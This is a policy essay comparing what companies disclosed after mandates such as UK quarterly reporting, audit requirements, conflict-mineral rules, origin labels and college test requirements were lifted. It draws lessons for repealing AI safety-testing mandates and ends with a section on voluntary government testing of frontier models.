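Britain required listed companies to report quarterly from 2007 until 2014. Some companies were already doing so and others started only because of the requirement, so researchers could track both groups before, during and after it.

### Quarterly reports in Britain

A 2004 EU directive created the requirement. The European Commission had wanted harmonized quarterly accounts, but Britain and several other member states objected, and the compromise was a short statement between the half-yearly results. In it, a company had to explain important events and describe its financial position in general terms. It did not have to publish a balance sheet, an income statement or even its sales, and outside auditors rarely reviewed the statement.

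*Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) counts 224 companies that already reported quarterly in 2007 and 515 that started because they had to. The table covers the first group.

| Year | Companies giving both sales and earnings | Companies giving less than that |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 82 | 73 |
| 2006 | 98 | 121 |
| 2007 | 81 | 143 |
| 2008 | 50 | 153 |
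| 2009 | 31 | 162 |
| 2010 | 33 | 140 |

The share of companies giving both figures fell from 52% in 2005 to 36% in 2007 and 19% in 2010. Until 2007, the share fell because more companies took up quarterly reporting and most of the newcomers left the figures out. The number of companies giving both figures hardly changed in that period, but it fell sharply after 2007. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found the same drop when comparing each company with its own earlier reports. The financial crisis hit in those years and may account for some of the drop.

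Their main explanation is that the regulator had declared a few paragraphs to be enough, and companies that had been giving more took this as permission to give less. In theory, some mandates crowd out voluntary disclosure by making silence less suspicious, but here the mandate did so by setting a low standard. A law that asks AI developers only for a general description of their tests could likewise lead those that now publish scores to stop. Repealing the law would then reduce disclosure very little.

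Nallareddy and colleagues also read 100 reports from 2010 closely. Only 14 gave either a full financial statement or both sales and earnings. Another 47 gave other numbers, such as industry-specific measures, and 36 gave no figures of this kind. The average report was five pages long.

### Who stopped after 2014

In 2012 John Kay, an academic reviewing the stock market for the government, recommended ending the duty to report quarterly because he thought it made managers short-sighted. The EU removed the duty from its Transparency Directive in 2013, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority dropped it in November 2014, a year before the EU deadline. Companies still had to publish half-yearly accounts and promptly disclose news that would move the share price. They also remained liable for knowingly or recklessly misleading statements in any report they chose to publish.

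In the first financial year without the mandate, 45 of the 516 companies in the sample (about 9%) stopped issuing the reports, and 471 continued. The table gives typical market values, calculated from the average logarithms that Nallareddy and colleagues report.

| | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Typical market value | About £170 million | About £360 million |
| Had published forecasts of sales or earnings | 51% | 72% |
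| Began quarterly reporting only because of the mandate | 80% | 78% |
| Return on assets | 1% | 3% |

Companies that had volunteered little beyond the legal minimum were the most likely to stop issuing the reports, and the clearest difference between them and the companies that continued was in forecasts. Size mattered too, but its effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for forecasts. The difference in profitability was not significant either. There is weaker evidence that energy companies stopped more often than others, perhaps because the oil price had fallen and they had losses to report.

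Pozen and colleagues thought the companies that stopped were reluctant disclosers by nature, since only nine of the 45 had reported quarterly before 2007. This argument fails because the companies that continued were just as likely to have started under compulsion (third row of the table). About 9% of the companies that the law had forced to start quarterly reporting stopped, compared with about 8% of those that had started voluntarily. The record of American health insurers suggested that companies which had complied only because of a mandate would be more likely to quit after repeal, but the British figures show little difference, at least in the first year.

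Company advisers and analysts gave the researchers several reasons why so few companies stopped reporting. The companies had already built the internal process, so another report cost them little. Investors had grown used to the reports and might take their end as a sign of trouble. Some managers also wanted a regular occasion to present their results in a good light, and feared that analysts would otherwise judge them by the quarterly figures of American competitors. One analyst suggested that companies run by their owners would rather stop reporting, but the researchers had no ownership data to test this.

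Companies that stopped issuing the reports were more likely to lose at least one analyst than those that continued, by an estimated 35 to 55 percentage points depending on the statistical controls. This finding also appears in the journal version of the study (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021). The remaining analysts' forecasts did not become less accurate, so those analysts probably found the information elsewhere. The companies that stopped also did not invest more than before, although Kay and the EU had hoped they would.

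Investors may also accept lower returns from companies that report frequently. Nallareddy and colleagues cite an American study by Fu, Kraft and Zhang, which found that companies' cost of capital fell by more than 0.6 percentage points when they reported more often. For a company worth £360 million, that would save over £2 million a year, far more than a five-page statement is likely to cost. But the American reports contained financial accounts, and British investors presumably valued a few paragraphs of prose much less.

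This is the best evidence for the optimists so far, with two reservations. First, it covers little more than a year, and in 2016 the main association of British asset managers called for an end to quarterly reporting, which would have made it safer for companies to stop later. Second, the reports that continued were mostly as thin as they had been under the mandate. Pozen and colleagues found that companies that kept reporting still wrote more prose than figures. The detailed quarterly results that many companies had published voluntarily in 2005 did not return when the mandate ended.

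### Singapore, where few promised to continue

Singapore had required larger listed companies to report quarterly since 2003. From 7 February 2020, the requirement covered only 109 companies. *Changes to the quarterly reporting framework for SGX-listed companies* (Tan and Lo, 2020) describes them as associated with higher risks, for example because an auditor had refused to approve their accounts or doubted that they could stay in business. All other listed companies could report every six months (The Phnom Penh Post, *Singapore REITs weigh option semi annual reporting*).

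A month later, Mak and Chew (2020) had found just five companies that said they would continue voluntarily, while many others had announced that they would stop. The count exaggerates the collapse because it covers early promises rather than later reports, and because some companies chose something in between. The bank DBS, for instance, dropped full quarterly reports but said it would still publish partial updates. The contrast with Britain is still large.

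Investors in Singapore did not press companies very hard to keep publishing full quarterly reports. In a poll of 40 analysts, institutional investors and people who sell shares to institutions, 75% preferred quarterly reports, but 95% said they would accept partial information each quarter. A separate poll by Credit Suisse found strong support for abolishing the quarterly reporting requirement. Such results give finance directors little reason to keep producing full quarterly accounts.

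The worst-performing companies also behaved as disclosure theory predicts. The exchange keeps a watchlist of companies with three successive years of losses. The new duty did not cover 22 of these companies, and none of the 22 volunteered to report.

One of the five volunteers, the engineering company Micro-Mechanics, told Mak that the main burden of reporting was the management time it took. Its finance chief had noticed that the shares traded more around each set of results, and he thought small companies with few analysts had the most to gain from reporting. Mak and Chew suggest that this openness helped the company's market value more than double in about four years. Good results could just as easily have made the company more willing to report.

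Some independent directors also said they feared receiving less information themselves, because managers might stop preparing full quarterly figures once nobody outside the company would see them. Repeal can thus reduce the evidence a company produces as well as the evidence it discloses. The board of an AI developer could face the same problem if it sees test results mainly because staff have to prepare them for publication.

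The design of the new rule may have further discouraged companies from reporting quarterly by choice. After February 2020, the companies reporting quarterly were mostly those the exchange considered risky, so reporting quarterly no longer showed that a company was unusually open. An investor who knew nothing else might have taken it as a bad sign. An AI law that made only developers with past incidents publish their test results could likewise discourage other developers from publishing theirs.

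Wang and Jongjaroenkamol's *Study on the risk-based quarterly reporting regime* (2024), supported by the exchange's regulator, found that the change had not harmed the market. According to SMU's *Companies' choices pivotal under current quarterly reporting regime* (2024), they think it gave companies more freedom to shape their voluntary disclosures and to use the savings elsewhere. The regulator had an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the British evidence that analysts' forecasts stayed as accurate as before.

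### The American proposal of 2026

American public companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. On 5 May 2026 their regulator, the SEC, proposed letting them file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, alongside their annual report (White & Case, *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, 2026). Companies of any size could do so, although the SEC asked whether it should restrict the option to smaller ones (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

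The SEC expects some companies to keep filing quarterly, some to publish nothing for the first and third quarters, and some to file half-yearly but still announce earnings in between. It says it cannot estimate how many would switch to half-yearly filing. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*, predicts that investors will keep most companies reporting quarterly and that those that switch will still announce quarterly earnings.

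If the law firm is right, companies would still publish almost all the numbers. But an independent accountant must review the financial statements in a quarterly filing, and the company must follow standard accounting rules. Neither requirement applies to an earnings announcement, so outside checking and comparability would decline even if every company still published something each quarter.

Investor groups oppose the SEC's plan to replace quarterly reporting. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII) argues in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer reports would make it harder to spot trends within a single company. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that bodies representing financial advisers and analysts warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. On its campaign page *200,000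 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, and expects the SEC to go ahead regardless. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when four finance and accounting professors said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the plan's benefits and understates its harms.

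The protests support both sides of the argument about repeal. Investors who care enough to protest will probably keep companies reporting by punishing those that stop. But these investors evidently don't trust their own bargaining power to replace the law.

### Audits that small companies could drop

An audit is closer than a quarterly report to what AI laws such as the one in Illinois require, because an outsider checks the company's work. Britain required audits for private companies with annual sales above a threshold, which it raised from £1 million to £5.6 million in 2004. Thousands of companies that had needed an auditor could then choose whether to hire one.

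Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, tracked companies' credit ratings after audits became voluntary. Ratings rose for companies that kept their audits, even though they were checked the same way as before, and fell for companies that dropped them.

To illustrate the first result, suppose six companies in ten have careful owners and default on 2% of their loans, while the other four default on 7%. When every company must have an audit, a lender cannot tell the two groups apart and expects a default rate of 4% from each company. Once audits are optional and only the careful owners buy them, the lender expects 2% from companies with an audit and 7% from the rest. The lender can now see which owners are willing to pay for an audit, which the mandate had hidden, even though the audit itself is no better than before.

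This is the optimists' mechanism, and it gives them an argument that the disclosure models left out. Repeal can make proof of safety more valuable to the developers that keep providing it, because it sets them apart once others are free to stop. This works only if buyers can see who has stopped. British companies that go without an audit must say so in their public accounts, which rating agencies read as part of their job. A hospital buying AI software has no similar register to show which developers have stopped providing proof of safety.

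The downgrades are harder to interpret because a company that drops its audit loses a check on its accounts and also reveals that it did not want one. Either could worsen its rating, but only losing the check makes the accounts less reliable.

In November 2010, Sweden lifted its audit requirement for very small companies, broadly those with no more than three employees and sales of up to three million kronor, then about €320,000. In 2017 the Swedish National Audit Office concluded that the reform's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and recommended making audits mandatory again for small companies. Companies that gave up their auditors had not grown faster than those that kept them, and the office saw a greater risk of accounting errors, tax evasion and other economic crime.

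The growth comparison is weak evidence that dropping the audit did harm, because owners who plan to expand and borrow have more reason to keep an auditor. It does count against the hope that savings on audit fees would help small firms grow. The finding on crime matters more for AI. A tiny company's audit had protected the tax authority and honest competitors as well as its bank, but the tax authority and competitors could not pay the company to keep it. People whom a misused AI model might harm likewise cannot pay its developer to have it audited.

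### Auditor checks of internal controls

A company's internal controls are the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to assess their own controls and have an auditor check the assessment. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies from it if the public held less than $75 million of their shares. Managers of the exempt companies still have to publish their own assessment.

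The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2013 that fewer than one in ten exempt companies bought the check anyway.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies reported sound controls when they probably had serious weaknesses, and not fixing these reduced their earnings by an estimated $719 million. Their share prices were also slow to reflect the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

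Adding the two losses would exaggerate the harm, because a late fall in a share price mostly shifts the loss from investors who sell before the fall to those who buy from them. The lost earnings alone are nearly twice the fees saved, but this ratio is rough because the estimates depend on a statistical guess about which companies had hidden weaknesses. The companies themselves bore the lost earnings, even though they had strong reason to avoid them. Managers who do not know that their controls are weak cannot judge what the check would be worth to them.

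This case is the closest of these to a developer that publishes its own safety report without an outside audit. The exempt companies still produced and disclosed assessments, and they usually reported no problems. Only the independent check was missing, and without it some of the assessments were wrong.

### Sustainability reports in the EU

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was due to require about 50,000 companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, and to obtain outside assurance of their reports. In April 2025 the EU postponed the requirement by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. In early 2026 it limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and sales above €450 million, exempting more than four fifths of the original group.

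The first signs of what companies do voluntarily come from Germany, which did not write the directive into national law in time. Its largest listed companies therefore did not have to use the new EU standards in their reports for 2024, but most of the 40 in the DAX share index applied them fully or in part. An older law already required them to publish some non-financial information, and they had spent months preparing for a requirement they expected within a year. Their behavior is evidence of how companies respond to a delay, and it may not be a good guide to smaller companies that now expect never to have to report.

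Most of the companies released from the directive had never filed a report under it, so they have no established reporting process to continue. A smaller group, with between 500 and 1,000 employees, had already reported for 2024, and its next few reports will be a better test of whether companies keep reporting without a mandate.

The EU also limited what could replace its mandate. Banks and large customers might have used contracts to get the same information from companies no longer covered, but a supplier with up to 1,000 employees may now refuse requests that go beyond a short voluntary standard. The limit was meant to spare small firms from too many questionnaires. A similar clause in an AI law would stop a bank from demanding the test results that a repealed mandate had once supplied, and the optimists depend most on such demands.

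### Why some proof lasted

In Britain, companies had reported quarterly for seven years, and about 9% stopped when the requirement was lifted. In the United States, small companies had never had to buy the check on their controls, and fewer than 10% bought it. In both countries, about nine in ten companies kept doing what they were already doing. Colorado repealed its AI Act before anyone had complied with it, so the American exemption is the better guide there, and a forecast based on British quarterly reports would be too optimistic. The British case would be more relevant if Illinois repealed its audit duty in 2032, after four rounds of audits.

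Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because Singapore's larger companies had reported quarterly for up to 17 years, and many still announced within about a month that they would stop. Cost probably explains why they acted differently from British companies. Singapore required actual accounts each quarter, while a British company could meet its duty with a few pages of prose. When reporting is cheap, companies gain little by stopping, and even a small risk of alarming investors is enough to keep them reporting. Companies keep up expensive reporting only if investors insist on it, and Singapore's investors had said they would accept less. After a repeal, AI developers are likely to keep running automated tests for longer than they keep commissioning outside audits, because rerunning a test costs about as much as the computing time, while an audit is a new expense every year.

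Investors sometimes punish companies severely for not reporting. The SEC's analysis of its proposal cites a 2008 study by Leuz and colleagues of American companies that "went dark", meaning they left the SEC's reporting system altogether. The companies' share prices fell sharply. Many were in distress or had poor prospects, so investors were right to read the decision as bad news. Shareholders can react this way because they know that every company has sales figures, and because a missing report is obvious on the day it was due. With most AI evaluations, outsiders don't know whether a company has results, and there is no due date to make a missing report obvious.

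Whoever is harmed by a company's silence also has to be able to respond. A lender that cannot trust a company's accounts charges more interest. The Swedish tax authority could not respond in a similar way to companies that dropped their auditors.

Requiring companies to state whether a check took place can preserve much of this pressure after the check itself is no longer required. British companies without an audit already state this in their accounts. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office recommended in 2013 that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether an auditor had checked their controls, and since 2020 companies have had to do so by ticking a box on the front of the annual report. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be one line in each system card naming the outside evaluator or saying "none". This would take almost no effort, and buyers would no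 longer have to guess whether a missing name meant that no outside evaluation took place.

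## Origin labels, supply-chain audits and test scores after the requirement was lifted

Financial reports and audits mainly serve investors and lenders, who can withdraw their money when a company stops disclosing information. Governments have also lifted requirements to prove where metals and meat came from and whether a house is sound, and many American colleges stopped requiring applicants' test scores. The users of this information range from shoppers, who have little power to demand it, to colleges, which can reject any applicant who doesn't supply it.

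### Conflict minerals in the United States

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from mines that produce tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Manufacturers use these metals in phones, cars and jewelry. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed companies report whether their products contain these metals from the DRC or its neighbors.

Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company first asks its suppliers where the minerals came from. If it has reason to think they came from the region, it must trace the supply chain further and file a longer report. The original rule also required the company to name any product it had not found to be "DRC conflict free" and to hire an independent auditor to check how it had traced the minerals.

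The Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes how these duties weakened. In April 2014, seven weeks before the first reports were due, an appeals court held that forcing companies to describe their products this way violated freedom of speech. SEC staff then said that a company needed an audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In April 2017 they added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the detailed tracing. That statement doesn't bind the SEC itself, and the rest of the rule stayed in force. According to the law firm Skadden, the relief still applied to the reports due in June 2026.

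The general audit duty therefore ended before any company had complied with it, while the tracing duty had applied to three rounds of reports.

| Year of report | Companies filing | Gave a first answer on origin | Linked minerals to the region or to scrap after tracing | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | – | 4 |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 23% | 6 |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 39% | 19 |
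| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 35% | – |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 17% | – |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 38% | – |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 35% | – |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 33% | 7 |

GAO estimates the percentages from samples of 100 reports, so each could be off by up to ten points. The tracing column covers only companies that did tracing. It also uses GAO's *Conflict Minerals* from 2021, its 2023 report and its review of the 2017 filings. Lumb (2017) gives the audit counts for the first three years.

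The number of companies filing fell by about 3.5% a year before the 2017 statement and by 3.3% a year in the six years after it. SEC officials suggest that the reasons include mergers and companies leaving the stock market. If companies had stopped filing because they no longer expected a penalty, as some people in the industry think, the decline would probably have sped up after 2017.

Companies also kept tracing their minerals. An estimated 78% of those that filed in 2020 did so, and 94% in 2023. In GAO's sample for 2017, only three companies gave the new statement as a reason for not filing the longer report, according to Cooley PubCo (2018). This seems to support the optimists, since companies continued this expensive work even though the regulator's staff had said they would not enforce the requirement to do it.

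Few companies, however, report tracing cobalt, which the rule doesn't cover but which they could trace in much the same way. Only 42 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 reported doing so. Not every company uses cobalt, and some tell their customers directly instead of the SEC. Still, the gap between this 4% and the 94% for the covered minerals is large enough that the legal duty probably explains most of the tracing, even without enforcement. The SEC could still decide to enforce the rule, and since 2021 an EU regulation has set sourcing standards for importers of the same four minerals.

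The statement may have stopped progress in disclosure without reversing it. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of companies that listed the smelters that processed their metals. It rose from 17% in 2014 to 31% in 2015 and 45% in 2016, then was 45% in 2017 and 46% in 2018. GAO's figures imply about 49% in 2020. Perhaps every company that could easily list its smelters had done so by 2016. But if the statement caused the plateau, comparing disclosure just before and just after it would miss most of the damage. AI evaluations are still improving, so ending a mandate early could do more harm by preventing later improvements than by making existing reports disappear.

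### An audit that depended on a phrase

Independent audits peaked in 2016, when 19 companies, or 1.5% of the total, filed one. By 2023 the share had fallen to 0.7%, and 114 companies that year explicitly cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not filing an audit.

Companies could avoid the audit by not using the phrase "DRC conflict free". Four companies in the 2017 sample used it, one of them without the required audit. No company in the 2023 sample used it. Of the companies that traced their minerals in 2023, 15% said they could tell whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of these said the minerals had not. That is nearly the same claim, but it needed no audit. If an AI law required an audit only for models that developers call "certified safe", developers would presumably avoid the audit by using another phrase, such as "extensively tested".

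Some independent checking continued further up the supply chain. An estimated 79% of companies in 2023 used data from programs that audit smelters. Relatively few smelters process the world's supply, so one audit can serve hundreds of manufacturers. Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it had a certificate, which gave smelters a commercial reason to pay for certification. An audit of a frontier model could similarly serve thousands of businesses that build products on it.

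The smelter programs have weaknesses too. Some smelters have withdrawn, arguing that the SEC's rule doesn't apply to many of their customers. Schemes that trace minerals from mine to smelter are also unreliable. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used one had let minerals from mines occupied by armed groups pass as conflict-free.

### Which companies kept up the quality

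The number of reports is a poor measure of their quality. Responsible Sourcing Network's *When They're Not Worried About Regulations, Companies Aren't Worried About Conflict Minerals* (2017) graded 206 companies, 80% of which scored lower than the year before. Walmart got the worst score because it filed nothing. The lowest-scoring industries included oil and gas, steel and building materials, which the network describes as less visible to the public. Some technology and jewelry companies said they would continue with or without a law.

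Responsible Sourcing Network campaigns for the rule and designs the scoring, so its explanation for the collapse in scores, that companies took advantage of weak enforcement, needs independent support. The average did not collapse further, and was 40.3 in 2018 and 40.1 in 2019, according to the group's *Mining the Disclosures 2019* (2019). Its *Global Lack of Reporting on Conflict Minerals and Cobalt* reports that technology companies averaged 54.2, a slight improvement.

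Baik and colleagues provide independent evidence that public attention matters. They counted how often people, not automated programs, downloaded each company's report from the SEC's website, and found that companies with more downloads were more likely to shift toward responsible sourcing. A well-known chatbot developer resembles the phone makers, while a vendor of software for sorting insurance claims is closer to the steel companies.

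The value of this proof is disputed. GAO found that the rule had not reduced violence in the eastern DRC and had probably helped it spread around gold mines. Baik and colleagues found that conflicts in mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions, using a different comparison and measuring from the first reports instead of from the 2010 law. If GAO is right, weaker audits did little harm to people near the mines.

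### Beef and pork labels

American supermarkets had to label cuts of beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The National Provisioner, a meat industry magazine, reports that packers could not mix cuts of different origins. Canada and Mexico challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization and won. Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork in December 2015, just as the two countries received permission to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* (2016). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) immediately stopped enforcing it.

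The case is useful because Congress lifted the origin-label requirement to avoid trade sanctions, not because shoppers had lost interest in the label. There seems to be no published count of how much beef and pork carried a voluntary origin label afterwards, but there is better evidence on what the label meant.

After repeal, a packer could put "Product of USA" on meat from an animal born and raised abroad if an American plant had processed it. The ranchers' group R-CALF USA (2025) says repackaging was enough. The cattlemen's association USCA (2020) complained in a petition to USDA that American beef no longer had an official definition. Both groups represent ranchers who compete with imports, but USDA came to a similar view. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, USDA's research found that shoppers overwhelmingly took "Product of USA" to mean the animal was born, raised and processed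 in the United States.

A loose origin label also takes away the reward for an accurate one. Suppose shoppers would pay $1 a pound more for beef from animals born and raised in the United States, and half of the beef labeled "Product of USA" comes from such animals. Shoppers who know this will pay 50 cents more for the label. A packer of imported beef gets the 50 cents with almost no effort. A packer of American beef gets the same 50 cents whether or not it keeps records that trace each animal, so it has no reason to keep them. Shoppers who don't know that only half of the labeled beef is American pay the full dollar, and half of them get imported beef.

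Laws against deception were little help here, because the department's own policy allowed the claim. A statement is false only if its words have a fixed meaning, and "independently tested" doesn't have one for AI models either. It could mean a month of work by outside specialists with full access, or an afternoon spent testing the public version of a chatbot.

In March 2024, USDA's food safety agency, FSIS, issued a rule that keeps the label voluntary but defines it (FSIS 2024). Since 1 January 2026, a plant that uses "Product of USA" has had to show that the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. According to an FSIS presentation, everything in a product with several ingredients must be American except spices and flavorings. Plants don't need advance approval for each label. They must keep documents that support the claim and give the agency access to them,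 according to Drovers' *FSIS Releases Updated Guidelines for Verification of U.S.-Origin Label Claims*.

The new definition does not make packers use the label. Agri-Pulse reports that the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, called three large food companies in one day to press them to buy American beef "and to put that label on". She would have little need to do this if shoppers were already paying enough extra for labeled beef. In early 2025, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to restore the mandate for beef. In Axios' *Are you eating USA beef?* (2026), the head of the Iowa Cattlemen's Association points out that a burger may still contain meat from several countries.

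### Home condition reports in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the buyer usually pays to find out what is wrong with a house. A 2004 law was meant to change this by making sellers provide a home information pack. The pack would include a home condition report, written by a qualified inspector before the house went on the market. The mortgage magazine MPA reported that the housing minister, Keith Hill, argued that too many sales collapsed because defects came to light late, and that one failure could bring down a whole chain of sales (four, on average).

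In 2006 the government dropped the condition report from the pack's compulsory contents, though sellers could still commission one. The rest of the pack became compulsory in stages from August 2007, and a new government suspended it in 2010.

Few sellers seem to have commissioned a condition report. In their surveying textbook, Melville and Gordon judge that sellers will have been "very unlikely" to do so unless they were desperate to sell or unusually helpful. This is an informed opinion rather than a count. But the UK government later set up a working group to find ways to increase the use of condition information, and the consultancy DTZ studied the costs and benefits of a plan to encourage it. Neither would have been necessary if sellers had been commissioning the reports widely.

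Cost was probably not the main obstacle. According to Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament, a government minister expected a report to cost about £280, which is under 0.2% of the price of a £150,000 house. Suppose the house has a 90% chance of being sound and would be worth £10,000 less if it were not. Sellers should then have been eager to buy a report they could hide if it was bad, because it would add £900 to the expected price. This figure comes from the earlier formula for a seller who tests when nobody else does, p(1 − p)D.

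The formula assumes that buyers believe the report, which was doubtful here. The minister said in his answer that the government was still working with lenders to ensure that they could rely on it. A buyer whose bank insists on its own inspection gains little from the seller's. A seller who finds out about rotten beams also cannot easily claim ignorance when the buyer's lawyer asks. Melville and Gordon say that a seller could only get unwelcome news from a report.

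Even without the seller's report, up to a third of sales in 2001 already involved a survey of the building's condition. But one buyer's survey doesn't help the next, so three people who each consider the same house may pay for three surveys. AI buyers could end up in the same position if every hospital has to test the same diagnostic program because none of them finds the vendor's results good enough.

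Scotland requires home sellers to provide a survey of the property. In the Scottish Government's *Consultation on the Home Report*, 80 of the 119 people and organizations that answered the question found the survey's level of information useful and appropriate. Most of the lawyers and estate agents did not, and many respondents complained about the frequent caveats. Respondents are not a representative sample, but the complaint is plausible, because a surveyor who risks a lawsuit over every missed defect has good reason to hedge. Someone who evaluates an AI model also has good reason to hedge.

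### Test scores in college admissions

American colleges, unlike shoppers, can reject applicants who withhold information. Most used to require a standardized test score, from either the SAT or the ACT. During the pandemic, when many students could not take a test, colleges made scores optional. Among colleges that use the Common App, a shared application form, the proportion that did not require scores rose from about a third to 89% in one year. The share of applicants who reported an SAT score fell from 73% in the 2019–20 season to 40% in 2020–21.

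Part of this fall came from students who had no score to report, and part came from students who chose not to report one. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examined individual applicants to 50 major colleges for entry in fall 2021, including the scores they withheld. Applicants withheld low scores and disclosed high ones. Their choices also depended on how selective the college was, what it said about its policy, how strong the rest of their application was, and whether the pandemic had made it hard for students near them to take a test.

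Dye's model of untested sellers predicts this last pattern. If few students in an area could take the test, a missing score is only weak evidence of a poor one, so a student with a poor score can safely withhold it.

Colleges had also promised not to hold a missing score against anyone. In the laboratory experiments in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, students with higher scores were more likely to report them, but fewer students reported when the school treated missing scores leniently. The drop from 73% to 40% therefore poorly predicts what will happen when AI buyers openly say that they will treat silence as a bad sign. It is a better guide to what will happen when buyers say nothing or don't care.

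### Withholding scores that would have helped

Researchers at Dartmouth College concluded in 2024 that some applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds had withheld test scores they should have sent. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik note that Dartmouth judges an SAT score "within context", which means that it takes the applicant's high school into account. A student who compares a score of 1400 with the college's published average may not know this.

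The average score a college publishes can be misleading. Conlin, Dickert-Conlin and Chapman (2013), in *Voluntary disclosure and the strategic behavior of colleges*, point out that a college with optional scores can report an average based only on the applicants who chose to submit theirs. Critics suspect that some colleges made scores optional to improve their rankings in this way.

Such averages could set off unraveling in reverse. Suppose students' scores are spread evenly from 1200 to 1600, and students submit a score only if it is above the college's last published average. When everyone had to submit, the average was 1400. In the first optional year, only the half above 1400 submit, and the college publishes an average of 1500. The next year, only the quarter above 1500 submit, and the published average rises to 1550. A student with 1480 now withholds a score that is 80 points above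 the average for all students.

Real students don't behave this mechanically, but AI developers face a similar comparison. Once the developers with the worst results stop publishing them after a repeal, a developer with a decent result might look at its rivals' system cards, conclude that it has done badly, and withhold its result too. A regulator or trade body could prevent this by collecting every developer's score in confidence and publishing only the average.

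Several of the most selective colleges, including Dartmouth, Harvard, Yale and MIT, have since started to require scores again. Each college could change its own rules without waiting for a legislature to act. Few AI buyers can restore a requirement on their own, though a national government or a group of large banks might be able to.

### The four cases by stage of supply

| | Produced | Disclosed | Independently checked | Comparable |
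|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals | Most companies still trace their minerals | Filings fell no faster than before; about half of companies name smelters | Audits of companies nearly vanished; audits of smelters continued | A shared supplier questionnaire survived |
| Beef and pork labels | Packers no longer had to record where animals came from for the label | Voluntary labels continued, in unknown numbers | Little to check until 2026, because the claim was so loose | Lost until 2026 |
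| Home condition reports | Sellers rarely commissioned them; some buyers paid for surveys | Rare | Depended on the buyer's own surveyor | No common report |
| College test scores | Fell during the pandemic | SAT reporting fell from 73% to 40% | Unchanged, because the testing companies issue the scores | Still good between applicants, worse between colleges |

In the two cases where disclosure remained highest, someone other than the seller had built a standard tool. The cases have little else in common. In 2023, 93% of the companies that surveyed their suppliers about minerals used the same industry questionnaire, and every SAT score is on the same scale. After 2006, house sellers had no such tool that buyers and banks already trusted.

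In two cases, companies could still use a familiar phrase after the legal duty behind it ended, with opposite results. "Product of USA" cost little to use, so packers could keep using it even as it lost its meaning. Companies stopped using "DRC conflict free", which kept its strict meaning because it required an audit. The 2026 beef rule is a middle course. It sets a strict definition but requires no audit in advance, only records that an inspector may ask to see. A legislature that repeals an AI testing mandate could do the same for "independently tested" by defining how much access the evaluator must have had and requiring developers that use the phrase to keep the evaluator's full report on file. Whether many developers would then use it depends on what buyers will pay, and the beef label is too new to provide evidence.

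## Safety evaluations published by frontier developers

President Trump has already repealed one mandate on AI developers, withdrawing in January 2025 the reporting duty that President Biden had imposed by executive order in October 2023. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the duty included tests of whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards (jailbreaking).

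The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and few if any models had reached that threshold before it ended. Only the government received the results, so buyers lost no information when the duty was repealed. The repeal could still have changed how much testing developers did and which outsiders they let check it.

### Government testing without a duty

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their models. The agreements continued after the order ended. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain, although no rule required it.

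The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026), and its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that the companies later fixed. Federal testing has therefore grown since the duty ended.

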